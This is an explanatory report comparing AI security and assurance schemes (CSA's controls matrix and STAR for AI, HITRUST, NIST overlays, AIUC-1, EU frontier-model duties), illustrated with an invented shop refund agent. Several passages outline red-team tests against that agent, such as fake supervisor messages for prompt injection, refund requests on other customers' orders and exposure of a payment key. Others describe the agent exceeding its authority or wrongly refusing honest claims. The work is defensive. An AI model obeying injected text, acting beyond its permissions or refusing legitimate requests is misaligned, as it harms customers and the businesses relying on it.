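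Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* and Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) have eight points on AIS-11 in common. For example, every organisation should define boundaries for each agent, keep the same rules from testing through to production, and check the boundaries with penetration tests. Each role then gets one extra piece of advice. The audit checks differ much more, as a comparison of Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) with Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) makes clear:

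| | The vendor, as application provider | The model's developer, as model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Extra implementation advice | Filter prompts and limit the rate of requests. Hold AI components to the same boundaries as back-end services | Isolate training environments, restrict their outbound traffic and require signed files, so that nobody can tamper with the weights |
| Where the audit starts | A list of the agent's roles, the interfaces it can call and the actions it may take | Whether the model supports agent-like behaviour, such as planning or calling tools |
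| Technical safeguards | Isolation or filters that stop the agent from exceeding its limits, and protection against reprogramming through user input | Refusals and output filters |
| Records | Logs of unauthorised actions and tool calls | Published limits on use in agents, and monitoring for signs of misuse |

The vendor's audit checks suit the refund agent well. An auditor would find "refund up to $100 on the customer's own order" in the list of permitted actions and then look for the software that enforces it. A sentence in the system prompt should not be enough. The auditor would also check whether people confirm actions in sensitive areas, as the shop's staff do for refunds above $100.

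The implementation and auditing guidelines for the model's developer match less closely. A developer could follow the extra implementation advice by securing its training servers, but the auditor would ask mainly about refusals and published limits. Both kinds of safeguard are sensible, but they protect against different things, so a vendor whose supplier has answered "yes" to AIS-11 should find out which kind the supplier has in place.

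The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) sets different checks for the shop. An auditor looks for a policy on using agents, staff training, a process for approving agent tools, monitoring, and vendor documentation. These checks seem designed for an office whose employees use agents. The shop could pass them without anyone looking at the refund cap, unless its approval process covers changes to settings as well as new tools.

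### From questionnaire to outside assessment

A vendor can earn STAR for AI Level 1 by publishing its completed questionnaire in the STAR Registry, CSA's public list of companies and their security assurance. CSA's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes this level as a self-assessment with no third-party audit.

One registered product resembles the refund agent. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Reachly Agentic OS* (2026) describes a platform for running agents. A conversational ordering agent for fast-food restaurants already uses the platform, which runs on Google Cloud and uses Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude models. The description lists strict separation between customers, detection of personal data, a defence against prompt injection and full audit trails as features, but gives no test results for these. A restaurant would have to look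 for evidence in the questionnaire.

The restaurant would also need to know who is responsible for what. Reachly is the application provider and probably the orchestrated service provider. Google provides a model and the cloud, and Anthropic provides another model. Reachly can describe how it separates one restaurant's data from another's, but it has to rely on Google and Anthropic for the security of the model weights. The listing dates from April 2026 and uses version 1.0.2 of the questionnaire, so it predates the 320-question version.

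An answer is useful to a buyer if it gives the control, the evidence and any duty that falls to someone else. Here are three invented answers from the refund agent's vendor:

| Control | Answer | Evidence | Left to another party |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIS-11, boundaries for agents | Yes. The payment software enforces the cap, allows one refund per order and checks that the order belongs to the customer | Current configuration and a log of blocked requests | The shop must reassess the risk if it raises the cap |
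| AIS-10, output validation | Yes, with a minor gap. The filters do not yet cover outgoing email. Fix due in March 2027 | Red-team report with 200 attempts, and the retest | Nothing |
| MDS-13, secure model serialisation | Not the vendor's duty, because it holds no model files | The model developer's registry entry | The model's developer |

The middle answer still counts as a "yes". Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025) allows this when the company documents its minor gaps, with plans and target dates for fixing them. The rule encourages companies to disclose problems, but it also makes a total of "yes" answers misleading. A vendor that answers "yes" to 300 of the 320 questions could have finished every measure behind those answers or left dozens incomplete, and only the notes would show which.

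The last answer is about storing a model in a file that can't run hidden code when someone opens it. The vendor has good reason to pass this duty to the model's developer, but the buyer should check that the developer accepts it in an entry covering the same model. If the developer leaves file checks to the companies that use its model, neither the developer nor the vendor is doing them.

A vendor can also submit its answers to Valid-AI-ted, an AI-driven CSA service that scores the questionnaire and suggests improvements. Microsoft did this for Microsoft 365 Copilot, and *Microsoft leads the way earning CSA STAR for AI 42001* (Om_Vaiti, 2025) lists the benchmarks as completeness, clarity and governance maturity. These are mostly qualities of the written answers, so a clear and complete account of the refund cap could score well even if an engineer had already switched the cap off.

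Level 2 adds outside assurance, though its meaning has changed. When it opened in November 2025, a company needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, for which a certifier audited its management system, and a questionnaire scored by Valid-AI-ted, an automated service. Neither required an auditor to check the matrix's controls one by one. Reavis (2025), in *Announcing the AI Controls Matrix and ISO/IEC 42001 Mapping*, called this version "provisional".

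CSA now offers four routes to Level 2: ISO/IEC 27001 (the information security standard), ISO/IEC 42001, both together, or a SOC 2 report. Each still requires a questionnaire that has passed Valid-AI-ted. In March 2026 CSA published *Requirements for Bodies Providing STAR for AI Certification*, for certifiers that assess companies against the matrix. CSA now describes the ISO/IEC 42001 route as including an assessment of the additional AI and cloud controls.

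A Level 2 badge from the first months may therefore rest on less checking than a recent one. The security company Andesite (2025) announced that it was the third in the world to earn the designation. Its press release is dated January 2025, which must be a misprint for 2026 because Level 2 did not exist until November 2025. A buyer should ask any badge holder for the date, the route and the auditor's report. Vendors can also display other marks beside their listing, including AIUC-1, but the Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* says that the governing body for each mark issues it.

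### What "no gap" means

CSA also compares the matrix with other frameworks. For each of its 247 controls, it records whether the other framework covers the same ground (no gap), only part of it (partial gap) or none of it (full gap). Bregkou gives these totals:

| Framework | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap | CSA's rating of the alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSI AIC4, a German catalogue for AI cloud services | 210 | 34 | 3 | Highest |
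| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 | 97 | 5 | High |
| AIUC-1 | 70 | 73 | 104 | High |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 | Moderate |
| NIST AI RMF and AI 600-1 | 18 | 119 | 110 | Lower |

The BSI in the first row is Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, which is unrelated to the British certifier with the same initials.

These figures measure how much of CSA's matrix the other framework covers. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, fully covers 145 of the 247 controls, or 59%. The figures don't show how much of ISO/IEC 42001 a company meets by following the matrix. If the matrix had nothing on management reviews, the totals would not show that gap. A vendor that writes "only 2% gap with ISO 42001" is describing how well the standard covers the matrix, but its customer probably wants to know how much of the standard the vendor meets.

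The Secure Controls Framework's table works in the opposite direction from CSA's. It starts from each NIST action and lists any matching control, which is more useful to a vendor whose customer has asked about NIST's actions. CSA's table is better for a company that already follows another framework and wants to know what the matrix would add.

CSA's ratings also involve some judgement, so the gap counts are a safer guide. AIUC-1 gets "High" with 104 full gaps, while the EU AI Act gets "Moderate" with 85. Bregkou explains that 97 of AIUC-1's gaps concern general matters such as physical security and staffing, which AIUC-1 is meant to leave to other standards. Bregkou also calls NIST's gaps expected and "by design", because NIST covers infrastructure security elsewhere, yet NIST gets the lowest rating.

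Partial gaps take the most work. In each of the 97 partial gaps for ISO/IEC 42001, a certified company has done something relevant but still has to identify what is missing. CSA's 2025 comparison pointed to parts of ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002 that might fill these gaps. A vendor that reuses the table should keep the partial gaps visible and record what is missing in each.

### Who has to red-team

The matrix's clearest provisions for red-teaming are in the auditing guidelines for AIS-09, on checking inputs, and AIS-10, on checking outputs. Under both, auditors should confirm that the application provider, the model provider and the AI customer each run regular red-team exercises and use the findings to improve their controls. For the refund agent, this means the vendor, the model's developer and the shop should all be testing.

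Under AIS-15, auditors of a model provider should look at red-team tests of whether the model can distinguish a user's text from system instructions. Under A&A-02, auditors of an application provider should look at records of red-teaming or penetration testing by independent specialists. The passages on AIS-09 and AIS-10 don't require independent testers or set a number of attempts or a pass mark.

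The text of AIS-09 and AIS-10 doesn't mention red-teaming. AIS-09 requires a company to validate, filter, modify or block harmful input as necessary, so a vendor could install a filter, never test it with attacks, and still answer "yes" in good faith. Only an auditor following the guidelines would raise red-teaming, so a Level 1 listing is weak evidence that any took place.

In its guidelines for customers, CSA tells auditors to confirm that the organisation doesn't rely only on its providers' audits. This is hardest for the small shop, which has 12 employees and is unlikely to have a red team. It could at least try a few forbidden refunds in a trial account after each settings change and keep the results.

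### NIST's overlays and HITRUST's certification

NIST is extending its own security catalogue, SP 800-53, differently, by writing overlays that select and adapt existing controls for a particular kind of system. The project began as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* explains that the agency changed the name in October 2026 after an executive order told agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

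NIST plans overlays for five uses: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. The single-agent overlay would suit the refund agent, but NIST's page does not list a draft of it. The latest document there is a January 2026 outline for predictive AI. NIST had intended to issue its first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in September. A vendor that claims to follow "the NIST agent overlay" should therefore have to say which document it means.

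HITRUST, an American certification body, already offers an AI security certification. It has up to 44 requirements, depending on the system, and addresses 13 threats, including prompt injection, data poisoning and excessive agency. One of the requirements is "Security evaluations such as AI red teaming". The certification is added to an ordinary HITRUST assessment and lasts one or two years, depending on the type of assessment.

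HITRUST certifies only organisations that provide a working AI system. The refund agent's vendor could qualify even though it didn't train the model, but the shop could not. HITRUST also rejects "built but not installed" software. In one of its examples, a job board's staff paste applicants' CVs into another company's chatbot by hand. The job board can't be certified because it has an AI-enabled process but no AI system of its own. Such a process could still treat applicants badly, so the rule leaves out some risky uses of AI.

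Certified companies can inherit controls from their suppliers. In another HITRUST example, a software company that uses an OpenAI model without fine-tuning it would probably want to inherit several controls from OpenAI, such as those that secure the training data. Inheriting a control is similar to passing on a duty in CSA's questionnaire, and the buyer again needs to see exactly what the supplier has accepted.

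### Old audits and harms without an attacker

The best argument for extending security catalogues is that vendors can reuse work they have already done. By CSA's count, at least 97 of its 247 controls concern general matters such as physical security, staffing and business continuity. A vendor with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 report probably has evidence for many of them. HITRUST estimates that health companies may be able to inherit 85% of the requirements in one of its assessments from a certified cloud provider. HITRUST sells these assessments, and the figure isn't specific to the AI requirements, but vendors could plausibly avoid much of the infrastructure work. The vendor would almost certainly have to do its own assessment of the refund tool.

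Security controls also limit some accidents. The $100 cap applies whether an attacker has tricked the agent or the agent has misread an order number.

One objection to relying on security controls for AI is that AI systems can do harm with no attacker and without exceeding their permissions. A refund agent that wrongly refuses customers who write poor English stays within every boundary the vendor set under AIS-11, and the log shows no unauthorised action. NIST's overlays focus on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, none of which clearly covers an unfair refusal. HITRUST acknowledges that companies it certifies must still deal with privacy, ethics and transparency.

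Both CSA and HITRUST include some harms of this kind. HITRUST's 13 threats include confabulation. CSA's AIS-10 covers "failure patterns and unwanted behaviour" as well as attacks. CSA's implementation guidelines give incorrect outputs as an example for application providers and biased outputs as one for model providers. Under A&A-06, auditors check that a model provider prioritises serious problems such as discrimination when it fixes audit findings, but this helps only if an audit has found the discrimination.

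The objection applies most strongly to testing. CSA's AIS-10 guidelines for application providers focus red-teaming on unsafe outputs, insecure handling of outputs, excessive agency and adversarial manipulation. A team could test for all of these thoroughly without testing the system on an honest refund claim.

The refund agent's vendor should therefore reuse its security audit for the servers and access controls, and test separately for wrongful refusals. It might submit 500 valid claims, half in fluent English and half in broken English, and compare the refusal rates. It could report the results under AIS-10 in the questionnaire, in a separate entry beside the red-team report, to show the shop that it tested for both fraud and unfair refusals.

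## Certifying an agent with repeated attack tests: AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a private certification standard for AI agents that requires outsiders to test a certified agent at least every three months. ISO/IEC 42001 lets the vendor decide which attack tests to run and when, and CSA's auditing guidelines call only for "regular" red-teaming. AIUC-1 also certifies a particular agent, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 certifies how a company manages AI.

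AIUC launched the AIUC-1 standard in July 2025. Insurance Journal (2025) describes AIUC's three lines of business: the standard, audits of agents against it, and liability insurance for AI vendors and their customers. In Fortune (2025), AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, compares AIUC-1 to SOC 2 reports, which start-ups use to reassure large customers about security. He expects insurance for agents to become as common as cyber insurance.

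### 51 requirements, some of them optional

The release of 15 July 2026 has 53 numbered entries. AIUC has merged two of them into others, which leaves 51 live requirements in six groups:

| Group | Live requirements | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| A. Data and privacy | 8 | A008, prevent leaks of credentials, such as the key to the payment system |
| B. Security | 10 | B006, prevent actions beyond the agent's authority |
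| C. Safety | 12 | C001, list the agent's risks and grade them by severity |
| D. Reliability | 4 | D003, restrict unsafe tool calls |
| E. Accountability | 15 | E004, name the person who approves each kind of change |
| F. Society | 2 | F001, prevent misuse for cyberattacks |

AIUC divides the measures under each requirement into "shoulds", which are the core of the requirement, and "mays", which a vendor can choose to add. ETSI uses "should" for a recommendation, so a reader who knows its standard could mistake AIUC's core measures for advice.

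A code with a decimal identifies the evidence for one or more measures. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls* reproduces the registry entry for D004, which is mandatory. The only evidence item for D004 is D004.1, a test report that also covers the assessor's qualifications and what the vendor did about the findings.

In its response to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC treats at least five whole requirements as optional, including C007 (flagging high-risk outputs for human review) and C009 (letting users stop or redirect the agent). Cabahu's *axigetik*, a marketplace listing for AIUC-1 consulting, counts 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls, though the count probably predates the July release. Two vendors with the same certificate could therefore run quite different sets of controls.

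The requirements also depend on what the agent can do. An agent that only generates text faces different requirements from one that runs code and browses the web, according to Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter whose author has joined the AIUC-1 consortium. The refund agent calls tools that move money, so its vendor could hardly argue that D003 and D004 don't apply.

A vendor can meet many of the requirements with documents. Drata (2026), which sells compliance software, worked with AIUC to map the standard to its own controls and offers ready-made policy templates. A template would cover much of E010, on acceptable use, but would not help with D004, which requires someone to attack the agent.

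### Six requirements for outside tests

Six of the 51 requirements call for outside testing:

| Code | What the testers look for | Possible test of the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| B001 | Weakness against adversarial inputs, including prompt injection | Paste in a fake message from a supervisor |
| C010 | Harmful outputs, such as angry replies, bias, deception and high-risk advice | Send the same complaint under different names |
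| C011 | Answers outside the agent's purpose | Ask for medical advice |
| C012 | Further high-risk outputs from the vendor's own list of risks | Submit honest claims in broken English |
| D002 | Hallucinations | Ask about a returns policy that doesn't exist |
| D004 | Tool calls that exceed the agent's authority or reach restricted information | Request a refund on another customer's order |

All six require testing at least once every three months, but the published text gives no number of attempts and no pass mark. For C010, the text suggests established benchmarks such as ToxiGen, a text dataset for testing whether models produce or detect hateful language. For the other five, the vendor and testers have to agree on what counts as enough.

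C012 depends on how candid the vendor is, because the testers work from the list of risks that the vendor writes under C001. If the list omits wrongful refusals, C012 doesn't require anyone to test for them. Testing under C010 might still catch them as bias, but only if the testers compare decisions as well as the wording of replies.

Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from the maker of a certified customer-service agent, estimates that certification takes four to ten weeks, including scoping, evidence collection, technical testing and a final audit report. The certificate lasts 12 months if the quarterly tests continue. The auditor reviews operational controls, such as policies and approval records, only once a year, so a buyer in the eleventh month is relying on evidence about those controls that is almost a year old.

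The tests are more recent, but they can still lag behind the product. If the refund agent's vendor ships a release every month, outsiders will test about four of the 12 releases in a year. For the rest, the vendor relies mainly on its own tests under C002, which apply to changes that need formal approval. AIUC suggests requiring approval for any change that moves performance on the vendor's evaluations by 10% or more. A small edit to the system prompt could make injections easier without affecting scores on ordinary customer requests.

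This schedule is still much better than a single test before launch. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

### The refund evidence, item by item

AIUC's refund illustration gives an evidence code for each link in the chain. The vendor might supply the following for the refund agent:

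| Evidence item | What the vendor supplies | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| D003.1, tool authorisation and validation | The configuration that allows only order lookups and refunds, and checks that each order belongs to the customer | The rule exists in software | Whether anyone switched it off later |
| D003.2, rate or transaction limits | The $100 cap and the limit of one refund per order | The software limits the loss on each order | The total loss if an attacker uses many orders |
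| D003.3, tool-call records | The log of refund requests, with amounts and outcomes | What the agent requested and what the software allowed | Whether a skilled attacker has tried |
| D003.4, human approval (optional) | Staff decisions on refunds above $100 | A person approved each one | Whether that person read the claim |
| D004.1, outside test of tool calls | A report of attempts to get forbidden refunds | How the tested version stood up to those attacks | Later versions and new attacks |

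The items are most useful together. In the invented test of 200 attempts, six refunds went to customers who didn't own the orders. Both limits under D003.2 worked as designed, and the flaw was a missing check under D003.1. AIUC gives "validating parameters before execution" as an example under D003 but doesn't specify that the order should belong to the customer requesting the refund. A vendor could submit its list of approved tools and satisfy a hurried auditor while still having the flaw, but a competent D004 test would probably find it.

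D003.4 is optional, so a vendor could leave it out and still obtain a certificate. That is awkward for the shop, whose whole arrangement for larger refunds depends on staff approval, so it should ask for D003.4 by number.

The shop still makes the final decision, and in AIUC's illustration the record of that decision includes approval conditions and a monitoring threshold. For example, the shop might approve the agent for chat but not email, keep the cap at $100, and suspend refunds if the payment software blocks more than 20 forbidden requests in a day.

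The shop may also not learn from the certificate which duties it has. AIUC-1's item E017.3 sets out the security responsibilities of the vendor and of the organisation that deploys the agent, but it too is optional. Without it, the shop could raise the cap to $500 and assume that the vendor's certificate still covers the risk.

### AIUC's mapping to the Financial Stability Board's practices

AIUC attached what it calls an illustrative mapping to its response, linking selected AIUC-1 evidence to each of the 12 sound practices in the FSB's draft. Unlike the Secure Controls Framework, AIUC doesn't grade the links as full or partial, so a bank has to work that out from the codes.

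The strength of the links varies a lot. For practice 9, on performance management, AIUC cites reports from all six outside tests, plus pre-release testing records and activity logs. A bank that bought a certified refund agent could ask for those reports and learn a good deal about how the agent performs.

Every item that AIUC cites for practice 10, on human oversight, is optional. C007 and C009 are optional requirements. Human review of high-risk outputs (C005.2 and C007.3) and human approval of sensitive tool calls (D003.4) are supplemental. The July text lists the last item, a record of each step the agent took (E015.2), as a "may". A vendor could therefore hold a valid certificate without any of the evidence that AIUC itself connects with human oversight, and a bank that saw only "practice 10: covered by AIUC-1" would not know that this evidence could be missing.

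The mapping also follows the June draft. The FSB released its final report in October, so anyone who reuses the table should check it against the final practices first.

AIUC acknowledges limits to what certification can do for a bank. Under its proposed wording for practice 12, a provider's certifications don't by themselves show that a particular use is properly configured and controlled. In its response, AIUC also distinguishes certification, which ordinarily means conformity with stated criteria, from assurance about a specific deployment.

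### What certified vendors disclose

Vendors tend to cite the number of tests when they announce certification. AI Era's *AIUC-1*, an independent reference page, quotes the automation company UiPath as citing "more than 2,000 enterprise risk scenarios" for its certification in March 2026. KPMG (2026), the US firm, reports more than 900 technical tests of aIQ Capture, an agent platform it built, including tests for prompt injection, hallucinations and content safety. CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* describes "thousands of adversarial scenarios" derived from real incidents. Candebat's *Intercom achieves AIUC-1 certification* emphasises independent audits and quarterly adversarial testing for Intercom, which makes Fin.

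These figures give the number of tests run, not how many the agent failed. An agent that failed 2% of its tests would fail about 18 out of 900 or 40 out of 2,000, and its announcement could use the same headline number as one for an agent that failed none. The published requirements set no maximum failure rate, so a buyer can't infer a limit on failures from the certificate either. The counts also aren't comparable with one another, since a "scenario" might be one prompt or a conversation of 20 turns.

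In a short disclosure, the refund agent's vendor could state that outside testers tried 400 times in October to misuse the refund tool in release 3.3, that the payment software accepted two of the attempts, and that neither worked in a retest after the fix. The shop would learn more from this than from a figure of 2,000 covering everything from rude replies to weapons advice. It could also ask a competitor for the same three numbers.

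As with ISO certificates, buyers need to check which system an announcement names. KPMG names one platform, aIQ Capture, so the certificate doesn't cover other agents KPMG's staff use with clients. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors and advisers, names its Field Agents. Zeltser points out that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so vendors can choose what to call an agent and which of their agents to submit. He recommends asking which tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, since a scope such as "the agent" probably leaves out something the buyer will use.

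Many of the certified companies are described as the first of their kind to earn the certificate. According to AI Era, UiPath was the first in enterprise automation and ElevenLabs the first in voice AI. KPMG calls itself the first of the Big Four accounting firms. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that BlackLine calls itself the first certified "agentic financial operations platform". Certifying early shows some willingness to undergo testing, but it also means that buyers have few similar certified products to compare.

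Auditors can use Fieldguide's platform to carry out AIUC-1 audits, which gives the company a second connection with the standard. Fieldguide's press release quotes Avani Desai, chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, praising "some of the most rigorous technical testing we've seen". AIUC runs the technical tests, and an accredited auditor such as Schellman assesses the controls. Buyers should give such praise in a client's press release very little weight and ask for the report.

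Some vendors also display AIUC-1 in the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA)'s public STAR registry. *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* shows the mark for a company that makes sales coaching software for insurers, banks and healthcare firms. The entry describes AIUC-1 as verifying a specific AI system or product through quarterly red-teaming and annual checks, a description that would read the same for any certified company. The arrangement makes certificates easier to find, and in CSA's announcement of it, AIUC's standards lead, Emil Bender Lassen, says it gives companies "a clearer and more efficient path" to show their commitment.

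### Which release the certificate refers to

AIUC updates AIUC-1 every quarter, according to the standard's website, as quoted by AI Era. A 12-month certificate will therefore usually outlast the release the auditor used.

In the first quarter of 2026, AIUC merged E007 (approvals of system changes) into E004, and E014 (transparency reports) into E017. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 items for the January release. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* says the January revision clarified existing requirements and added controls for voice agents.

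The July release has 51 requirements. Resilient Cyber's earlier description of the standard stops at A007 and B009, so the two additions appear to be A008, on credentials, and B010, on secure patterns in code that an agent writes. There would also have been 51 requirements before the mergers, so "meets all 51 requirements" could refer to either list.

A008 matters for the refund agent, which needs a secret key to use the payment system. One of its core measures is secure storage of such keys, for example by fetching a key only when it is needed instead of keeping it in the text the model reads. If the key is in that text, a successful prompt injection could expose it, and an attacker could then call the payment system directly. The January release did not include A008, so an auditor using that release in March 2026 did not have to check for it, but the certificate would still run until March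 2027.

In its response to the FSB, AIUC recommends that an assurance record state the version of the criteria, the date and scope of testing, and any open findings. A vendor's mapping should include the same details, for example "AIUC-1, July 2026 release, D004.1, tested October 2026". Frequent updates mean more work for vendors, but a standard for agents that stayed the same for five years would be of little use.

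The volunteer group behind the Top 10 for Agentic Applications has identified where the standard may need to go further. OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026), published on 25 May, is a crosswalk that runs in both directions. A security team can start from an OWASP risk, such as tool misuse, and find the related AIUC-1 requirements, or start from a requirement and find the risks. It also identifies eight priority areas where AIUC-1 may need new or broader requirements. OWASP's summary highlights five of them. The July release has text that bears on each:

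| OWASP's area | Closest text in the July release | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | A unique identity for each agent that others can verify cryptographically (A003) | Optional |
| Runtime containment | Isolated environments for code that the agent runs (B006) | Optional |
| Architectural monitoring | Alerts when an agent tries to reach unauthorised systems (B006) | Core, but possibly narrower than OWASP has in mind |
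| Supply chain attestation | Digital signatures for models and software components (B008 and E004) | Optional |
| Schema controls | Checks that data passing to and from tools has the expected form (B008) | Optional |

The matches are approximate, and some of this text may predate the crosswalk. The July release probably didn't close the gaps, because most of the relevant measures are optional for vendors. A buyer who cares about a particular gap should ask whether the vendor selected the optional measure that addresses it.

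Schema controls are probably the most relevant to the refund agent. A schema check would reject a refund request with a negative amount or two order numbers, but it would accept a correctly formatted request for someone else's order.

AIUC's references also need updating. The July text cites the 2023 edition of NIST's classification of attacks on AI as an example for B001. NIST published a newer edition in March 2025, and AIUC lists it among the sources for the same response.

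### One company, several roles

According to AIUC's response, accredited outside auditors currently assess the controls, while AIUC runs the recurring technical tests, reviews the material and issues the certificate. AIUC also wrote the standard, accredits the auditors and earns money from insurance.

Other schemes divide these jobs among separate organizations. A company that certifies management systems under ISO/IEC 42001 didn't write the standard, and a separate accreditation body can check its work. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) governs SOC 2, while independent accounting firms write the reports. Zeltser concludes that AIUC-1's claim to be a standard rests on AIUC's own authority. arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry in a catalogue of software quality standards, warns that a single small company drives the initiative.

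The testing is third-party in the sense that AIUC is a separate company from the vendor. However, if AIUC refuses a certificate, it earns only what it charged for the work, and a standard with few certified companies would attract few buyers. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings became inflated. He also cites Zack Korman, who argues that AIUC's combination of roles creates conflicts of interest at every step.

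AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives AIUC a reason not to certify weak agents, because it bears the losses if it also insures them. This is a better answer than most certifiers could give, as an ISO certifier doesn't pay when a certified company's AI causes harm.

The strength of this answer depends on who pays the claims. Mindgard, a security company, reports that AIUC earns commission on a partner insurer's policies. If so, the insurer would bear much of the immediate loss, and AIUC would mainly lose commission and reputation. Those losses give AIUC an incentive, but a weaker one than having to pay every claim. Claims data would help settle the matter, but there can't be much yet. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) dates that policy to February 2026 and mentions backing from traditional insurers.

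The incentive also works only for losses that lead to a claim. If the refund agent gives away $50,000, the shop will notice and look for someone to cover the loss. But if the agent wrongly refuses 500 customers who write poor English, most of them will probably give up, and no insurer will hear about it. The insurer's financial stake is therefore no reason to trust AIUC's tests for unfair refusals.

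AIUC discloses in its response that it has a commercial interest in third-party assurance. It states that certificates should "inform, and never substitute for, institutional and supervisory judgment", and warns that reliance on a few assurance providers or testing methods can become "a source of correlated false confidence". That warning applies to AIUC-1, because if AIUC's tests miss a type of attack, they could miss it in every certified agent. Opening the technical tests to several accredited laboratories would reduce that risk and also separate the tests from the decision to issue a certificate.

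Schellman (2026) became the first accredited AIUC-1 auditor in February, and Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm, announced its full accreditation on 4 November. Having more auditors gives vendors a choice and makes the scheme less dependent on one firm. But because vendors choose their auditors, competition could also hurt the credibility of AIUC-1 audits. Zeltser notes that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already hurt the credibility of SOC reports.

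*AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the AICPA and AIUC have launched a joint assurance certification for AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. The partnership partly answers the complaint that AIUC-1 had only AIUC's authority behind it, but it doesn't by itself change who runs the attack tests.

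Even sympathetic commentators have reservations about parts of the standard. Resilient Cyber praises the tool-call requirements as AIUC-1's clearest difference from general AI standards, but calls the safety group "incredibly opaque and subjective". Zeltser advises buyers to look closely at the testing behind the safety and society groups, where documents alone can satisfy some requirements. For F001 and F002, the core evidence is the model developer's own test results, so the certificate partly relies on that company's claims. The evidence for the refund tool is stronger because a tester can count forbidden payments.

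### What the certificate is worth to an insurer

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says that a recognised standard lets underwriters sort applications and issue policies faster, and can identify which controls to verify. It favours a performance-based standard. AIUC-1 is partly performance-based because it requires tests, but without a published pass mark, an underwriter still needs the test results.

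The same paper points out that a certificate can give an insurer grounds to refuse a claim. In cyber insurance, insurers and companies can dispute cover when a company has let its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate lapse or misrepresented it. An AIUC-1 certificate depends on tests every three months, so a vendor has more chances to miss a deadline. If the refund agent's vendor postpones its July test until September and an attacker steals refunds in August, the insurer may question whether the certificate was still valid.

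AIUC raised $40 million in September 2026. In *AIUC $40m*, Neely (2026) argues that insurance will discipline companies faster than any framework document: "The premium becomes the audit." That goes too far, because a premium combines many risks into one price and doesn't show which control is weak. More usefully, he advises company directors to ask who insures a vendor's agent and what the policy excludes. TBPN Digest describes the ElevenLabs policy as covering data leaks and financial loss from hallucinations. A refund that an attacker obtains by prompt injection doesn't clearly fall under either, so a shop offered similar cover should ask the insurer whether such refunds are covered and get the answer in writing.

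## Frontier developers' own frameworks under EU and Californian law

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, write their own safety frameworks, and laws in the EU and California specify what these must cover. With AIUC-1 or ISO/IEC 42001, an outside body writes the requirements and the company shows how it meets them. A frontier developer, by contrast, decides for itself which test result would make a model too dangerous to release, then runs the test and publishes part of the result.

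These frameworks concern catastrophes, such as an epidemic that someone starts with a model's help. In the refund example, they apply to the company that licensed its language model to the vendor. They are irrelevant to the $100 cap, but the vendor may want to cite them as evidence about its supplier.

### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

*Article 55* of the EU's AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the usual cut-off as 10²⁵ calculations during training, although the European Commission can also designate a model below it. The article requires the developer to:

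- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and document that testing
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- keep track of serious incidents and report them
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack

Adversarial testing is another name for red-teaming, so these developers have a legal duty to do it. But the article doesn't specify how many attempts they must make or what counts as a pass.

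The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies more detail. Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, reports that nearly 1,000 participants helped to develop it. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The Code's Safety and Security chapter deals with Article 55. A template by METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, names the four risks that every signatory has to address:

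| Systemic risk | What a developer would worry about |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | The model helps someone to make or use such a weapon |
| Loss of control | People can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system |
| Cyber offence | The model enables large, sophisticated attacks, for instance on a power grid |
| Harmful manipulation | The model changes the beliefs or behaviour of many people by deceptive means |

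For each risk, the developer defines tiers based on what a model can do. A cyber tier might be "can break into a well-defended company network without human help". The tiers have to be measurable, and the developer has to decide in advance which ones it will accept. CSET explains that developers choose their own level of acceptable risk, but that setting it beforehand keeps them from adjusting it when they decide whether to release a model. A developer is supposed to release a model only when every systemic risk is at an acceptable level.

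The Code's methods for evaluating a model include question sets, practical tasks, red-teaming and "uplift" studies, which compare what people can do with and without the model's help. The developer must also bring in independent outside evaluators. It can skip this step if the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception could matter, because few organisations can test a model for bioweapons risk.

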